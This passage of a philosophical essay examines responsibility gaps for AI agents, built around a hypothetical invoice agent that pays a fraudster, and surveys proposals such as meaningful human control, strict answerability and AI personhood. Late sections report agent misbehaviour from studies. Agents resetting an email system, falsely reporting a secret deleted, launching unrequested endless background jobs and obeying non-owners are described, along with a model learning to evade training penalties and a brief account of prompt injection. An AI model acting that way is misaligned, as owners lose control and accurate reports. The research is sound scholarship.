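It is harder to tell whether the firm and the builder took every reasonable precaution. Königs admits that with new and unpredictable technology it is difficult to say which risks people should anticipate and how much effort they should put into reducing them. He expects that we will therefore blame some people too much and others too little. He sees this as a problem of knowledge, since each person is responsible to some degree even if we can't work out the degree. That is convincing where a profession has a settled standard of care. A new field may not have one yet, as when computer worms were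 new, and there may not always be a fact about what a careful person would have done.

If everyone was careful, the remaining option is to accept that nobody is responsible. Königs reports that Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer count something as a gap only if it is "surely appropriate" to hold somebody responsible. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* places them among the philosophers who explain the gap away, along with Simpson and Müller. On this approach, a harm for which nobody is responsible is an accident, and the urge to punish someone for it is a mistake. Himmelreich tries to show that the commander has something to answer for, but this argument does not require that.

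*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) leaves less room for treating harm as an accident. It places responsibility "unambiguously" with human actors and institutions, even where their control is limited. It also compares modern AI with early automata and artificial beings from legend, such as Talos and the Golem. The comparison suggests that worries about handing decisions to artificial servants are old, but it can't show who is to blame when careful people could not have foreseen the harm.

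### Would a gap matter?

Some critics argue that a responsibility gap would do little damage even if it existed. The handbook chapter argues that two purposes of holding people responsible, preventing further harm and showing respect for victims, can both be achieved without blame. If a hiring system ignores every cover letter from a woman, a programmer may be able to correct it, which would prevent a repetition even if there were no one to punish. The chapter grants that some systems may be too complicated for their designers to find the fault. Respect for victims doesn't require punishment either, because a funeral also confirms that the victim mattered.

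Königs makes a similar point about war. A government could build monuments to the people its autonomous weapons have killed, or commanders could observe a minute of silence. Better still, they could do everything possible to avoid killing civilians, which might even require autonomous weapons if these make fewer mistakes than soldiers. It may look disrespectful to kill people when no one is responsible, but he says this is only a convention, which we should change or ignore if the weapons would save lives. Simpson and Müller also think responsibility is not the crucial moral question about military robots, and care more about whether the robots distribute risk fairly.

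Another worry, raised by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, is that people who can legitimately avoid blame will take less trouble to prevent harm, and that victims will be less likely to get compensation. Königs replies that there is never a responsibility gap when people are careless, so it remains fair to blame them, punish them and make them pay. He adds that it may sometimes be fair to make people pay even when they are blameless. This seems right in principle, but incentives depend on what people expect to happen to them. If nobody can say what due care requires, a company may expect to get away with taking less care, whether or not it would be fair to blame the company.

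Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) describes three ways people cope with tragic choices. They may persuade themselves that the choice was not really tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the psychological consequences. All three have drawbacks. Passing the choice to an autonomous machine has fewer, but only if we accept that sometimes no one will be responsible for it. The advantage is easiest to see for the person who would otherwise have to choose. A family whose relative did not get a ventilator may feel that the hospital used a machine to avoid facing them. Somebody also decided to let the machine choose, and by Himmelreich's argument that person still has to explain that decision.

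In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne objects that Königs cannot both accept that there are responsibility gaps and remain untroubled by them. The phrase "responsibility gap" implies that something that ought to be there is missing, so a gap that troubled nobody would make no more sense than a calamity that troubled nobody. This objection is mostly about words, since Königs could talk about an absence of responsibility instead and ask again why it should worry us.

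A more substantial reply starts from what the victims lose. In Sparrow's view, killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin". A monument honours the dead, but their relatives don't learn from it why they died or get an acknowledgement that anything went wrong, and a funeral doesn't help a cyclist who survives. The minute of silence seems to show respect largely because the commander observes it. His silence would mean much less if he had no more to do with the deaths than a stranger.

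The public may also lose something. In earlier work, Danaher argued that people have an innate desire to see wrongdoers punished and that machines will increasingly leave that desire without a proper target. According to Königs, Danaher worried that this would undermine trust in the legal system. Königs doesn't think a frustrated desire to blame is a serious problem, and he finds it odd to wish for more guilty people just to satisfy it. He has a point about punishment, but victims and the public also want to know what happened, hear someone admit it, and be sure it won't happen again.

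Answerability can provide most of this even where nobody is culpable. Himmelreich's rescue commander owes an explanation, and perhaps an apology, whether or not she did anything wrong. The claim that gaps are harmless is therefore fairly plausible if only culpability is missing, but much less plausible if nobody is answerable either. The applicants the hiring system rejected would then have no one to ask for an explanation or a correction, and the programmer might never hear that anything was wrong.

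### Being responsible and holding people responsible

Oimann and Tollon think the debate about responsibility gaps has made little progress because its participants are repeating an older one without noticing. Philosophers used to assume that we should hold people responsible because they are responsible. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), Peter Strawson appeared to reverse this order by putting reactions such as resentment at the centre of his theory. Some philosophers still hold that certain capacities, such as control and knowledge, make a person responsible, and that our reactions are at best a fairly good guide to who has them. Others think responsibility consists in being open to such reactions. A crude version of the second view would imply that small children became responsible if most people started blaming them. Its defenders therefore add that the reaction must be fitting, which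 means that there is a reason of the right sort for it.

Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by these assumptions. Five begin with capacities. Of these, Sparrow and Heather Roff believe in gaps, while Himmelreich, Danaher and Steven Kraaijeveld are sceptical. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh begin with practices and deny that there is a gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who begins with practices and believes in gaps. This isn't surprising, because if our practices determine who is responsible, a new kind of machine may simply be a reason to adapt those practices.

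Their main example is Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020). On their reading, Tigard treats responsibility as a changing practice with several parts, such as holding people accountable and asking them for their reasons. AI may disrupt some of these parts, but it does not create a single gap in which all responsibility disappears. Coeckelbergh stresses that people are responsible to others, so an account of responsibility for AI must also consider the people AI affects.

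This approach has trouble with experiments that show people are willing to blame robots. Someone who begins with capacities can say that these people are wrong because robots lack the capacities that blame requires, but someone who begins with practices must either take blaming robots seriously or explain why it isn't fitting. Oimann and Tollon mention a person who fears a piece of wood in the water because she takes it for a snake. Her fear is reasonable given what she believes, but it isn't fitting. Blaming a robot may be a similar mistake, though it seems hard to show this without appealing to what robots can and cannot do, and so to capacities again.

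Their diagnosis explains some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. They classify authors largely by vocabulary, treating words such as "control" and "autonomy" as signs of the capacity view, and they admit that what these authors say could have other explanations. More importantly, Sparrow and Himmelreich are on the same side of the older dispute but disagree about whether control over a risk is enough for responsibility, and choosing between capacities and practices does not settle that.

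The argument about whether gaps matter fits the diagnosis better, because it depends on what blame is for. If blame is meant to prevent harm, correcting the machine may be enough. If it is meant to show respect for victims, it matters whether other gestures can show that respect too. And if people deserve blame just because they did wrong, the harm itself is the only thing to regret when no one did wrong.

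Oimann and Tollon also complain that both sides mostly discuss autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, and only in general terms. They recommend looking at concrete cases, because differences in what systems can do and where people use them may significantly affect who is responsible.

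## Proposals for assigning responsibility where control is missing

An unpaid supplier may want the people behind the invoice agent to take the blame, explain what happened, or give an assurance that it won't happen again. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that these involve different kinds of responsibility, each of which can be missing for its own reasons. They divide the responsibility gap into four parts and doubt that any single remedy closes them all.

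### Four gaps and one unpaid invoice

A culpability gap opens when people do something wrong but have a good excuse. Automated driving, for example, involves a driver, a car maker, several software companies, a standards agency and a traffic regulator, and data from other drivers may change how the car behaves. Because so many parties contribute and the software is so opaque, there may be no one who could have foreseen or prevented a particular crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies and bureaucracies produced gaps like this long before machine learning did. There is probably no such gap in the invoice case, since the firm and the agent builder have only a weak excuse, but it is hard to say how much blame each deserves.

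Moral accountability is people's duty to explain their reasons and actions to one another, whether or not anyone is to blame, so it is close to answerability. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis, and the program's designers may not know either. Companies make this worse by keeping their methods secret. The gap is only partial in the invoice case, because the firm can explain why it set the limit at £50,000 and the log shows that the agent paid the number from the lookup. But nobody can say much about why the model didn't mention the mismatch.

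Public accountability requires officials and public bodies to justify their conduct to a forum that can question them and impose consequences. Case managers used to meet citizens and use their own judgement. Now programmers and data analysts make many of the important choices when they turn legislation into software. Public agencies often buy this software from companies that aren't accountable to voters, and in some American states contractors have been unable or unwilling to explain errors in welfare systems. The firm in the invoice case is private, so this gap in public accountability doesn't arise there. It would arise if a city council used the same agent to pay housing benefit and a tenant's money went to a fraudster.

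Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals. A gap opens when people don't recognise this duty or aren't able or motivated to fulfil it. A manager at an IT company may believe that the side effects of its products are not her concern. Soldiers may know they must use a new weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors. The invoice case seems to have both problems. The firm, the agent builder and the lookup provider could each regard false account details as somebody else's concern. The clerk may have known she ought to check the payments, but the summary she read left out the account numbers.

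In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues that AI creates gaps in accountability and active responsibility, but not in culpability. The invoice case fits that pattern fairly well.

The gaps also affect one another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who understand a system's limits, and know they have a duty to prevent harm, can fairly be blamed if they deploy the system anyway. Closing the active responsibility gap beforehand would therefore make it easier to find someone culpable afterwards. They don't expect much from explainable AI on its own, because an explanation that a few experts piece together weeks later doesn't help anyone foresee or prevent the harm.

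### Tracking and tracing

One proposal builds on meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned the phrase into a philosophical account of the control people need so that responsibility does not "evaporate". Its two conditions, tracking and tracing, apply to the machine together with the people and organisations around it.

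Tracking requires this whole system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. The machine doesn't have to do this alone, because a person working with it can supply the response. Some machines, such as a self-driving car in its own lane with readable signs, may meet the condition unsupervised.

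Baum and colleagues apply tracking to AI agents using an earlier distinction between proximal and distal reasons. Proximal reasons concern a single action, while distal reasons include plans, values and the commitments that come with a role. They imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a sensible justification for every meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. Although the agent responds well to the proximal reasons for declining each meeting, it responds badly to a distal one, the research leader's commitment to her students.

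The invoice agent failed in a similar way. It followed its instruction to confirm bank details with the lookup, but two conflicting account numbers did not change what it did. The instruction was meant to keep money away from fraudsters, and the conflict should have mattered to anyone with that purpose in mind.

Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design, development and use who understands what the system can and cannot do. That person must also be aware that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role. Probably no one in the invoice case met all these conditions. The model developer knew nothing about the firm, and the firm may not have known what the model does when its sources conflict. The agent builder came closest but had not considered a false lookup.

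Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want the two conditions to prevent scapegoating as well as impunity. They return to the Uber crash in Arizona, where the legal process concentrated on the safety driver because she could have stopped the car. If we also ask whose plans the car's behaviour reflected, we find Uber, which chose to test unfinished software on public roads, and the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think both deserve some blame, at least provisionally, and owe the victim's relatives an explanation.

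Baum and colleagues describe a problem that Veluwenkamp found with tracking. If a firm cares only about paying quickly, an agent that tracked this motive perfectly would not be under meaningful control, so the reasons that count must be good ones, not just whatever moves the firm. But good reasons may be reasons for everybody. Everyone has some reason to keep money from fraudsters, so we can't tell from an agent's response to that reason who should answer for the agent. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with roles, as when the research leader has a special reason to make time for her students because she is their supervisor. They accept that this limits their account to cases where someone clearly has such a role. Tracing seems better suited to picking out a person in any case.

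A firm could also satisfy both conditions only on paper, by appointing an agent supervisor, sending her on a course and keeping inspection records that nobody reads. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and admit that their framework makes it easier to detect but doesn't prevent it. They also hold that organisations should postpone deploying current high-risk agents if those agents cannot meet the framework's requirements, which resembles Sparrow's advice to armies.

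### Control gaps

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that any harm that seems to fall into a responsibility gap is either nobody's fault or indirectly the fault of designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. They think it is a mistake to look for a missing culprit. The real problem, in their view, is that some machines expose people to too much risk.

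Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So whenever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and the definition contradicts itself.

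The charge of incoherence works only against people who accept the definition. Many believers in gaps could say that blame only seems fitting. Da Silva's gap, for instance, is between strong intuitions and what the leading theories allow, and an intuition can be coherent even if no theory can satisfy it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's explanation of such intuitions is more persuasive than the charge of incoherence. They argue that people forget that someone can do wrong and have an excuse, and that people overlook those who are indirectly to blame, such as safety managers who never installed equipment that would have prevented a factory accident.

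Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also think it is misleading to compare machines with adult humans. Sparrow says that a person who did what the aircraft in his example did would face war crimes charges. They answer that a young child is a better comparison, because we don't blame young children. This weakens the comparison between the invoice agent and a careless clerk, but it doesn't make the payment look like bad luck, since we would blame a firm that let a young child pay its invoices.

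One proposal is to speak of control gaps instead of responsibility gaps. An agent has a control gap if it has less moral control than it ought to have or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Today's machines lack this ability, but engineers can build them to behave more as if they had it. How much moral control a machine needs depends on the risk it poses to others. A drunk driver has a control gap because he poses an unacceptable risk, but a sober driver who has an accident because the sun was in her eyes does not. The people who design, build and regulate a machine have a duty to close its control gaps, and they are at fault if they neglect it, even if no accident follows.

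Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to close a gap, three of which would have helped the supplier. One is to give operators meaningful human control, for example by showing the clerk both account numbers before the money leaves. Another is to put safety barriers around the agent, such as a permission that blocks a payment when the numbers differ, or a delay during which the bank can cancel it. A third is to change the conditions in which the agent works, perhaps by requiring lookup providers to confirm every change of account by telephone. The fourth is to turn the machine into a genuine moral agent, which the firm could not have done.

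This proposal openly changes the subject from blame to risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can reply that risk leads back to blame, because people who neglect their duty are culpable for the resulting harm. But they go too far in inferring that every control gap in an artificial agent must be due to a failure by the people behind it. A driver with undiagnosed epilepsy is not to blame for exposing others to a risk that nobody would knowingly accept. Similarly, a careful builder may fail to discover a dangerous weakness in a model. The agent would then have a control gap for which nobody was culpable, so the responsibility gap would remain.

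Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that Simpson and Müller's tolerance levels would leave this decision to engineers. Experts may honestly believe that they did everything others could expect of them, and the public may reasonably disagree. For this reason, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions in medical negligence cases. The same problem arises for control gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that the standard may be stricter for machines than for people, but they don't say who should set it.

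### Responsibility without fault

Someone may still owe the victim something even if nobody is culpable. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that developers may not be to blame for what autonomous systems do, because they work in large teams, far from the eventual harm, and cannot fully predict it. In one of Goetze's examples, armed drones mistake a mountain village for an insurgent base and kill a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. Goetze argues that the developers must still take responsibility for such a death.

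Goetze bases developers' responsibility on ordinary norms about vicarious responsibility, where one agent is in some sense responsible for what another does. Developers have a special connection with the systems they design, which Goetze calls moral entanglement, and it gives them duties that a bystander doesn't have. Goetze considers it arbitrary for lawmakers to make developers pay, or for professional bodies to write a rule into their codes of conduct, without a reason why the responsibility is theirs.

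Dog ownership is a useful comparison. If a well-trained dog bites a visitor for the first time, the owner may have done nothing wrong, but we would still think badly of her if she pointed this out and did nothing more. She ought to apologise, help the visitor and keep the dog away from future visitors.

A sceptic could object that the gap was about blame, that Goetze concedes nobody is to blame, and that a duty to put things right is something else. The Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022), which considers what would be so bad about a future with much less human responsibility, describes some views on which being responsible for a harm just means deserving blame for it. On those views, Goetze's proposal leaves the gap open.

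But the dog owner has her duty because her dog did the biting, and she owes it to this visitor in particular, unlike a general duty to help people who have dog bites. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers responsibility gaps from the victims' side, focusing on how they can make sense of what has happened to them. A person who comes forward, explains and makes amends helps victims a good deal, even if she doesn't deserve punishment. Goetze's proposal gives them such a person to turn to, though it doesn't provide a culprit.

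It is harder to decide who is entangled with what, because the model developer, the agent builder and the firm all shaped what the invoice agent did. Goetze concentrates on computing professionals, but in the dog comparison they seem closer to the breeder, and the firm to the owner.

People might also be able to make themselves responsible. Kiener (2025) argues that taking responsibility could be a normative power, an ability to change what people owe one another by saying so. We use such powers when we make promises or give permission. On this account, the firm's director could tell the supplier that her company takes responsibility for the lost £40,000, and she would then owe answers that she may not have owed before.

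Whether this changes the subject depends on the kind of responsibility the director is trying to take on. She cannot make herself culpable by saying that she is, just as an innocent person does not become guilty by confessing, but she can much more plausibly make herself answerable. Her statement can therefore fill the gap if the supplier is missing an explanation, but not if it is missing a culprit. The bigger weakness is that nobody has to make such a statement. The companies in the invoice case could all keep quiet, and a company might gladly take responsibility for small harms while saying nothing about large ones.

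Kiener's idea of strict moral answerability applies to people whether or not they volunteer for it. Like some legal offences, it doesn't require intention, recklessness or negligence. Baum and colleagues, including Kiener, apply it to AI agents. In their account, someone who puts an agent to work has a duty, because of her role, to guard against certain types of harm. If such a harm occurs, she has to answer for it even if her precautions were faultless.

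The philosopher David Shoemaker's theory of responsibility leads to an objection. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and she had no such opportunity if the harm was unforeseeable. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, because taking precautions against a type of harm is a way of responding to the reasons against it. She could take them without knowing when or how the harm would occur. This reply is convincing as long as she could foresee that type of harm, but if she couldn't, it is hard to see which precautions she had the opportunity to take.

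Strict answerability is the proposal least vulnerable to the objection that it changes the subject, because it keeps a connection to blame. The person who must answer can justify what happened by showing that it wasn't wrong, or admit that it was wrong and offer an excuse. If she can do neither, she is open to blame. People with a stake in the matter, such as the supplier, have the power to demand this answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the model arrived at its output.

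Baum and colleagues developed this account for a single person who supervises one or more agents. They leave out cases with several supervisors and cases in which the supervisor is an institution, so it doesn't yet cover the firm in the invoice case. They do say that two parties can both be fully answerable for one harm, since responsibility is not a pie in which one person's slice makes the next one smaller. This is the abundance of responsibility that Kiener had predicted. It could leave the supplier with four sincere letters of explanation and no £40,000, because Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question. (No-fault liability is the law's main answer to it.)

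### Making the agent itself answerable

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider giving some obligations to the agent itself. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign for practical purposes. They think the bundle can be split, so that an agent could enter into contracts and face sanctions without having the right to vote. They don't argue that agents are conscious or rational enough to count as persons.

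Proponents of allowing claims against an agent itself have their strongest case when the agent has no owner. An agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers could still be running years after its owner's death when it does some harm. If volunteers around the world contributed to its code, it may be practically impossible to trace the harm to any one person or company. The victim may then have no claim against anyone other than the agent.

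Maritime law dealt with a similar problem long ago. Ships can cause immense damage, while their owners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. Courts therefore allow claims against the ship itself, without assuming that it has a mind. If the owners don't come to court and pay what they owe, the court can seize the ship or its cargo and sell it to compensate the victim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. The agent would need an "address", their term for a stable identity through which others can find it, contact it and impose sanctions on it. It could get one by registering with an authority or through a cryptographic identity system.

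Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, denies that language models can be morally responsible. The argument is about transformers, the type of neural network behind most of these models, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to its actions can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent must regard its actions as its own, and its thoughts must mean something to the agent itself, not just to people who interpret them.
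3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based models have neither thoughts of this kind nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. So they cannot be morally responsible.

Keshet argues that responsibility stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions, and compares models to a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only for the people who look at it, and if it is wrong, the thermometer is faulty but not mistaken. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word or word fragment, and in most set-ups the software then picks one partly at random. In Keshet's view, the resulting variation is not choice, even in models that write out their reasoning first, because they produce the reasoning in the same way.

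The conclusion may well be right, but the support for premise 4 is weaker than it looks. Keshet describes training as learning to predict human text and says that sampling plays no part in it. Developers now also train an agent on the results of its own sampled attempts, so some of its behaviour reflects what worked and not only what people tend to write. Keshet also considers functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does and not on what it is made of. Keshet replies that a model could have the right functional organisation without its states meaning anything to it, but functionalists deny that this is possible.

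Keshet makes a better point about commitment. A model may generate a claim that people ought to keep their promises and later a justification for breaking one, without being committed to either. People also contradict themselves, but we can hold them to what they said. The invoice agent could produce an explanation for the supplier, but it would be worth little as an answer if the agent were not bound by it and might give a different one tomorrow.

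Leibo and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, since courts seize ships even though ships have no thoughts or commitments. But Keshet's argument does count against one option they mention, "culpability and contracting without consciousness attribution". They have shown that making an agent liable could be useful, but if culpability means deserving blame, a court cannot create it by emptying the agent's account.

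In 2017 the European Parliament proposed a form of "electronic personhood" for robots. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such schemes could draw attention away from people's culpability and their duty to build safe systems. Firms might also find these schemes useful, because they could limit what a firm has to pay. If the supplier in the invoice case had to sue the agent, it could recover only the money the firm had chosen to leave in the agent's account. Owners come to court to defend a ship because it is valuable and hard to replace, but software is easy to copy, so the firm could surrender its agent and start another the same afternoon.

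Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would say that anyone who sets up an agent to escape blame is still indirectly to blame for what it does. They are right about blame, but a firm that wants to protect its money may not care much about being blamed.

The objection is much weaker if victims can sue the agent as well as the people behind it. Claims against ships are helpful because they give victims a target when the owners are out of reach. Leibo and colleagues recommend personhood above all for agents whose owners are dead or impossible to identify. But the invoice agent belongs to a firm with an office and a bank account, so the supplier would gain little from a claim against the agent. For an agent to outlive its owner, someone has to build it to fund itself and then release it, and it might be simpler to forbid that than to work out how to sue the software afterwards.

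## Whether external tools and plugins widen the gap

Matthias wrote about machines that change their own rules while they work, but the model in the invoice agent stayed the same. We need to know whether his argument applies to agents like this one before asking what tools add to the gap.

### Matthias's premises and today's agents

According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most language-model agents run on frozen models because retraining is costly and complicated. The model's weights, which are set in training, stay fixed, so the agent can adapt only through what the model reads, including its instructions, notes from earlier tasks and the results of tool calls. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory and sometimes control code after each task. These agents change their rules in use, as Matthias's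 premise requires, but the new rules are mostly ordinary text, and he worried much less about rules that people can read and correct.

Storing an agent's rules in readable form helps only if somebody reads them. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) used simulated banking requests to test a memory system made by their own company. After each attempt, the agent learned whether it had succeeded and wrote down a rule for similar situations. Across four attempts per task, its success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent that could search the same bank policies but kept no memories. When the agent also received the correct solution after a failure, the ratio was 2.6. Anyone could have read the rules, but in this set-up software filtered, merged and deleted them without human involvement. The system can also share one agent's rules with other users' agents, so a firm's agent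 might follow a rule that nobody at the firm has seen.

Learning of this kind can also make an agent worse at other tasks. Chen and colleagues gave agents one type of task after another. In one test, the first type required the agent to ask users for missing details. In the second, nothing was missing and needless questions counted against the agent. A method that rewrites part of the agent's instructions raised its success rate on the first type by 15.5 percentage points, but the agent lost 13 of those points after practising on the second. Learning one task sometimes also made agents worse at tasks they had not yet tried. An agent's behaviour can therefore change after it has passed its tests, even if nobody has changed the model.

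Matthias also thought that learning machines would have to give up the separation between training and use. Most developers have kept it, but the coding company Cursor retrains its model on users' interactions and can release a new version every five hours. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, the model learned to produce broken tool calls to avoid penalties. Nobody had programmed or wanted this behavior. But the company does the retraining and decides when to release each version, whereas Matthias's elevator changed its own settings inside the customer's building. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) treats combining memory with weight updates during use as an open research problem. If this combination became routine, Matthias's premise would fit agents much better.

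An agent can be unpredictable even when its weights are fixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and airline customer service. They ran each task five times and, where the model allowed it, turned off the deliberate randomness in its outputs. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Even without deliberate randomness, the calculations still vary a little, for example with how busy the server is. Reliability improved only slightly across models released over 24 months. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) likewise warns that an agent may succeed at a task once and fail when it repeats it.

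In the customer service tasks, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for anyone who uses an agent to handle invoices. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were not severe.

Matthias is still right that neither the maker nor the operator can predict the particular mistake, even though the model no longer learns in use. But the firm could have run its agent on a thousand mock invoices and counted how often it paid the wrong account. This kind of unpredictability doesn't make the agent very different from the artillery in Sparrow's example, for which the commander remains responsible.

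Some of Matthias's other premises fit this case better than others. The agent does act beyond its maker's view, because the model developer normally cannot see the firm's invoices or the lookup's database. Matthias also thought supervision was often impossible, but a clerk with both account numbers could have checked this one payment in seconds. She couldn't do this for an agent that made hundreds of calls an hour.

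### What tools add

Testing an agent on a thousand mock invoices is a good guide to how it will handle real ones only if the real ones arrive under similar conditions. Tools make this less likely, partly because an agent can combine them in many ways. With 20 tools, a task that takes five calls has 3.2 million possible sequences. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, describe an agent whose skills, or add-on capabilities, each pass a safety review, but which breaks regulations when it uses them together. They argue that nobody is culpable for the result because nobody designed the combination.

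The number of sequences makes this argument look stronger than it is, because most of the 3.2 million are harmless or pointless and the dangerous ones fall into a few recognisable groups. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) discusses OpenClaw, open-source software for running agents. A user asks it to organise some project materials and send an update, and it sends the materials to the wrong group. The fault might lie in the vague request, the agent's planning, the plugin that fetched the documents or the settings that allowed the message. This looks like a problem of many hands, since it may be hard to choose between these causes, but anyone who connects private files to a messaging tool can foresee a leak.

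Tools also turn the model's output into actions. If a chatbot had only recommended the fraudster's account number, a clerk would have had to enter it herself and might have looked at the invoice. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that coding assistants can be useful despite their mistakes because a person reviews their work. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a good assistant but unacceptable without supervision. When the agent pays directly, nobody checks the payment before it goes out, and the money may be impossible to recover.

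Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that words alone can create a responsibility gap. If a chatbot promises a supplier payment by Friday, someone seems to owe the supplier that payment. The chatbot seems unable to bear this responsibility, and Löhr doubts that we can simply treat its owner as having made the promise. Tool calls may make responsibility easier to assign. When the payment service receives an instruction with the firm's credentials and takes the money from the firm's account, it is clear that the firm paid, even if it is unclear who promised to. This doesn't show whether anyone at the firm was to blame.

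A better argument for a wider gap is that others can change an agent's parts after its release. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the example of a careful developer who builds an agent for testing computer security, with the best available safeguards. Later, the user replaces the agent's language model, or the model's provider upgrades it. The developer still contributed to what the agent does afterwards and may still have duties because of its role, but there is less reason to blame the developer. The same is true if a plugin provider suddenly changes its product, because nobody has tested the agent in exactly the form that causes the harm.

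But developers know that software changes. A builder who connects an agent to a plugin that can change without notice has accepted that risk, much as the driver with epilepsy accepted hers. Some changes also matter less than one might expect. When Rabanser and colleagues renamed or reordered the data that tools returned, most models still performed well. Rewording the user's request caused more trouble. The lookup in the invoice case returned false information in the usual format, which is probably more dangerous than a change of format.

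False information is hard for an agent to handle because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Hu and colleagues cite a success rate of up to 47% for such attacks against GPT-4, now an old model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* lists prompt injection among the ways an agent can depart from what its user asked for. The lookup result contained only a wrong number, with no hidden instruction, so a filter for suspicious commands would have let it through. In both cases someone outside the chain is to blame, but it remains an open question whether anyone inside it should have been prepared for the deception.

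### Agents of Chaos

Much of this argument relies on imagined cases, but *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) records what went wrong with six working agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, and each had an email account, a chat account, file storage and its own virtual computer on which it could run commands. An agent could edit any file in its workspace, including its own instructions, so these agents were closer to Matthias's learning machines than the invoice agent is. Each had an owner who controlled its set-up. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

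In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole email set-up, which it called the "nuclear" option, and it did so after she approved twice. The owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

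Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw or the model's provider. The case is a poor example of a true responsibility gap, because the researcher knew how drastic the reset was and the team had deliberately left the agent's tools unrestricted. But it does show that an agent can improvise with its tools in ways no programmer would have specified, in this case by dismantling the email system when it couldn't delete a single message.

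In another case, a researcher told two agents to keep replying to each other, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). They also started designing a system for coordinating their work, and one of them set up a job to check for new messages indefinitely. The owner had not asked for any of this but had to pay for it, though the bill was presumably small. When the researcher asked an agent to keep watching a file, it started two background programs that would never stop by themselves and reported that the set-up was complete.

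Shapira and colleagues found that the agents did not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners. They tended to do what the most urgent, most recent or most forceful speaker wanted. The researchers conclude that responsibility in such systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs. Their evidence supports the claim about enforcement better than the claim about attribution. Owners could not count on the agents to put their owners' interests first, but the researchers could reconstruct who had asked for what, often message by message, and this is a large part of deciding who is responsible.

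The researchers aimed to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. They gave the agents far more freedom than a sensible firm would allow. The agents also resisted some manipulation. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, and another refused to alter stored emails directly, even after the researchers tried several arguments.

### What a record of tool calls can show

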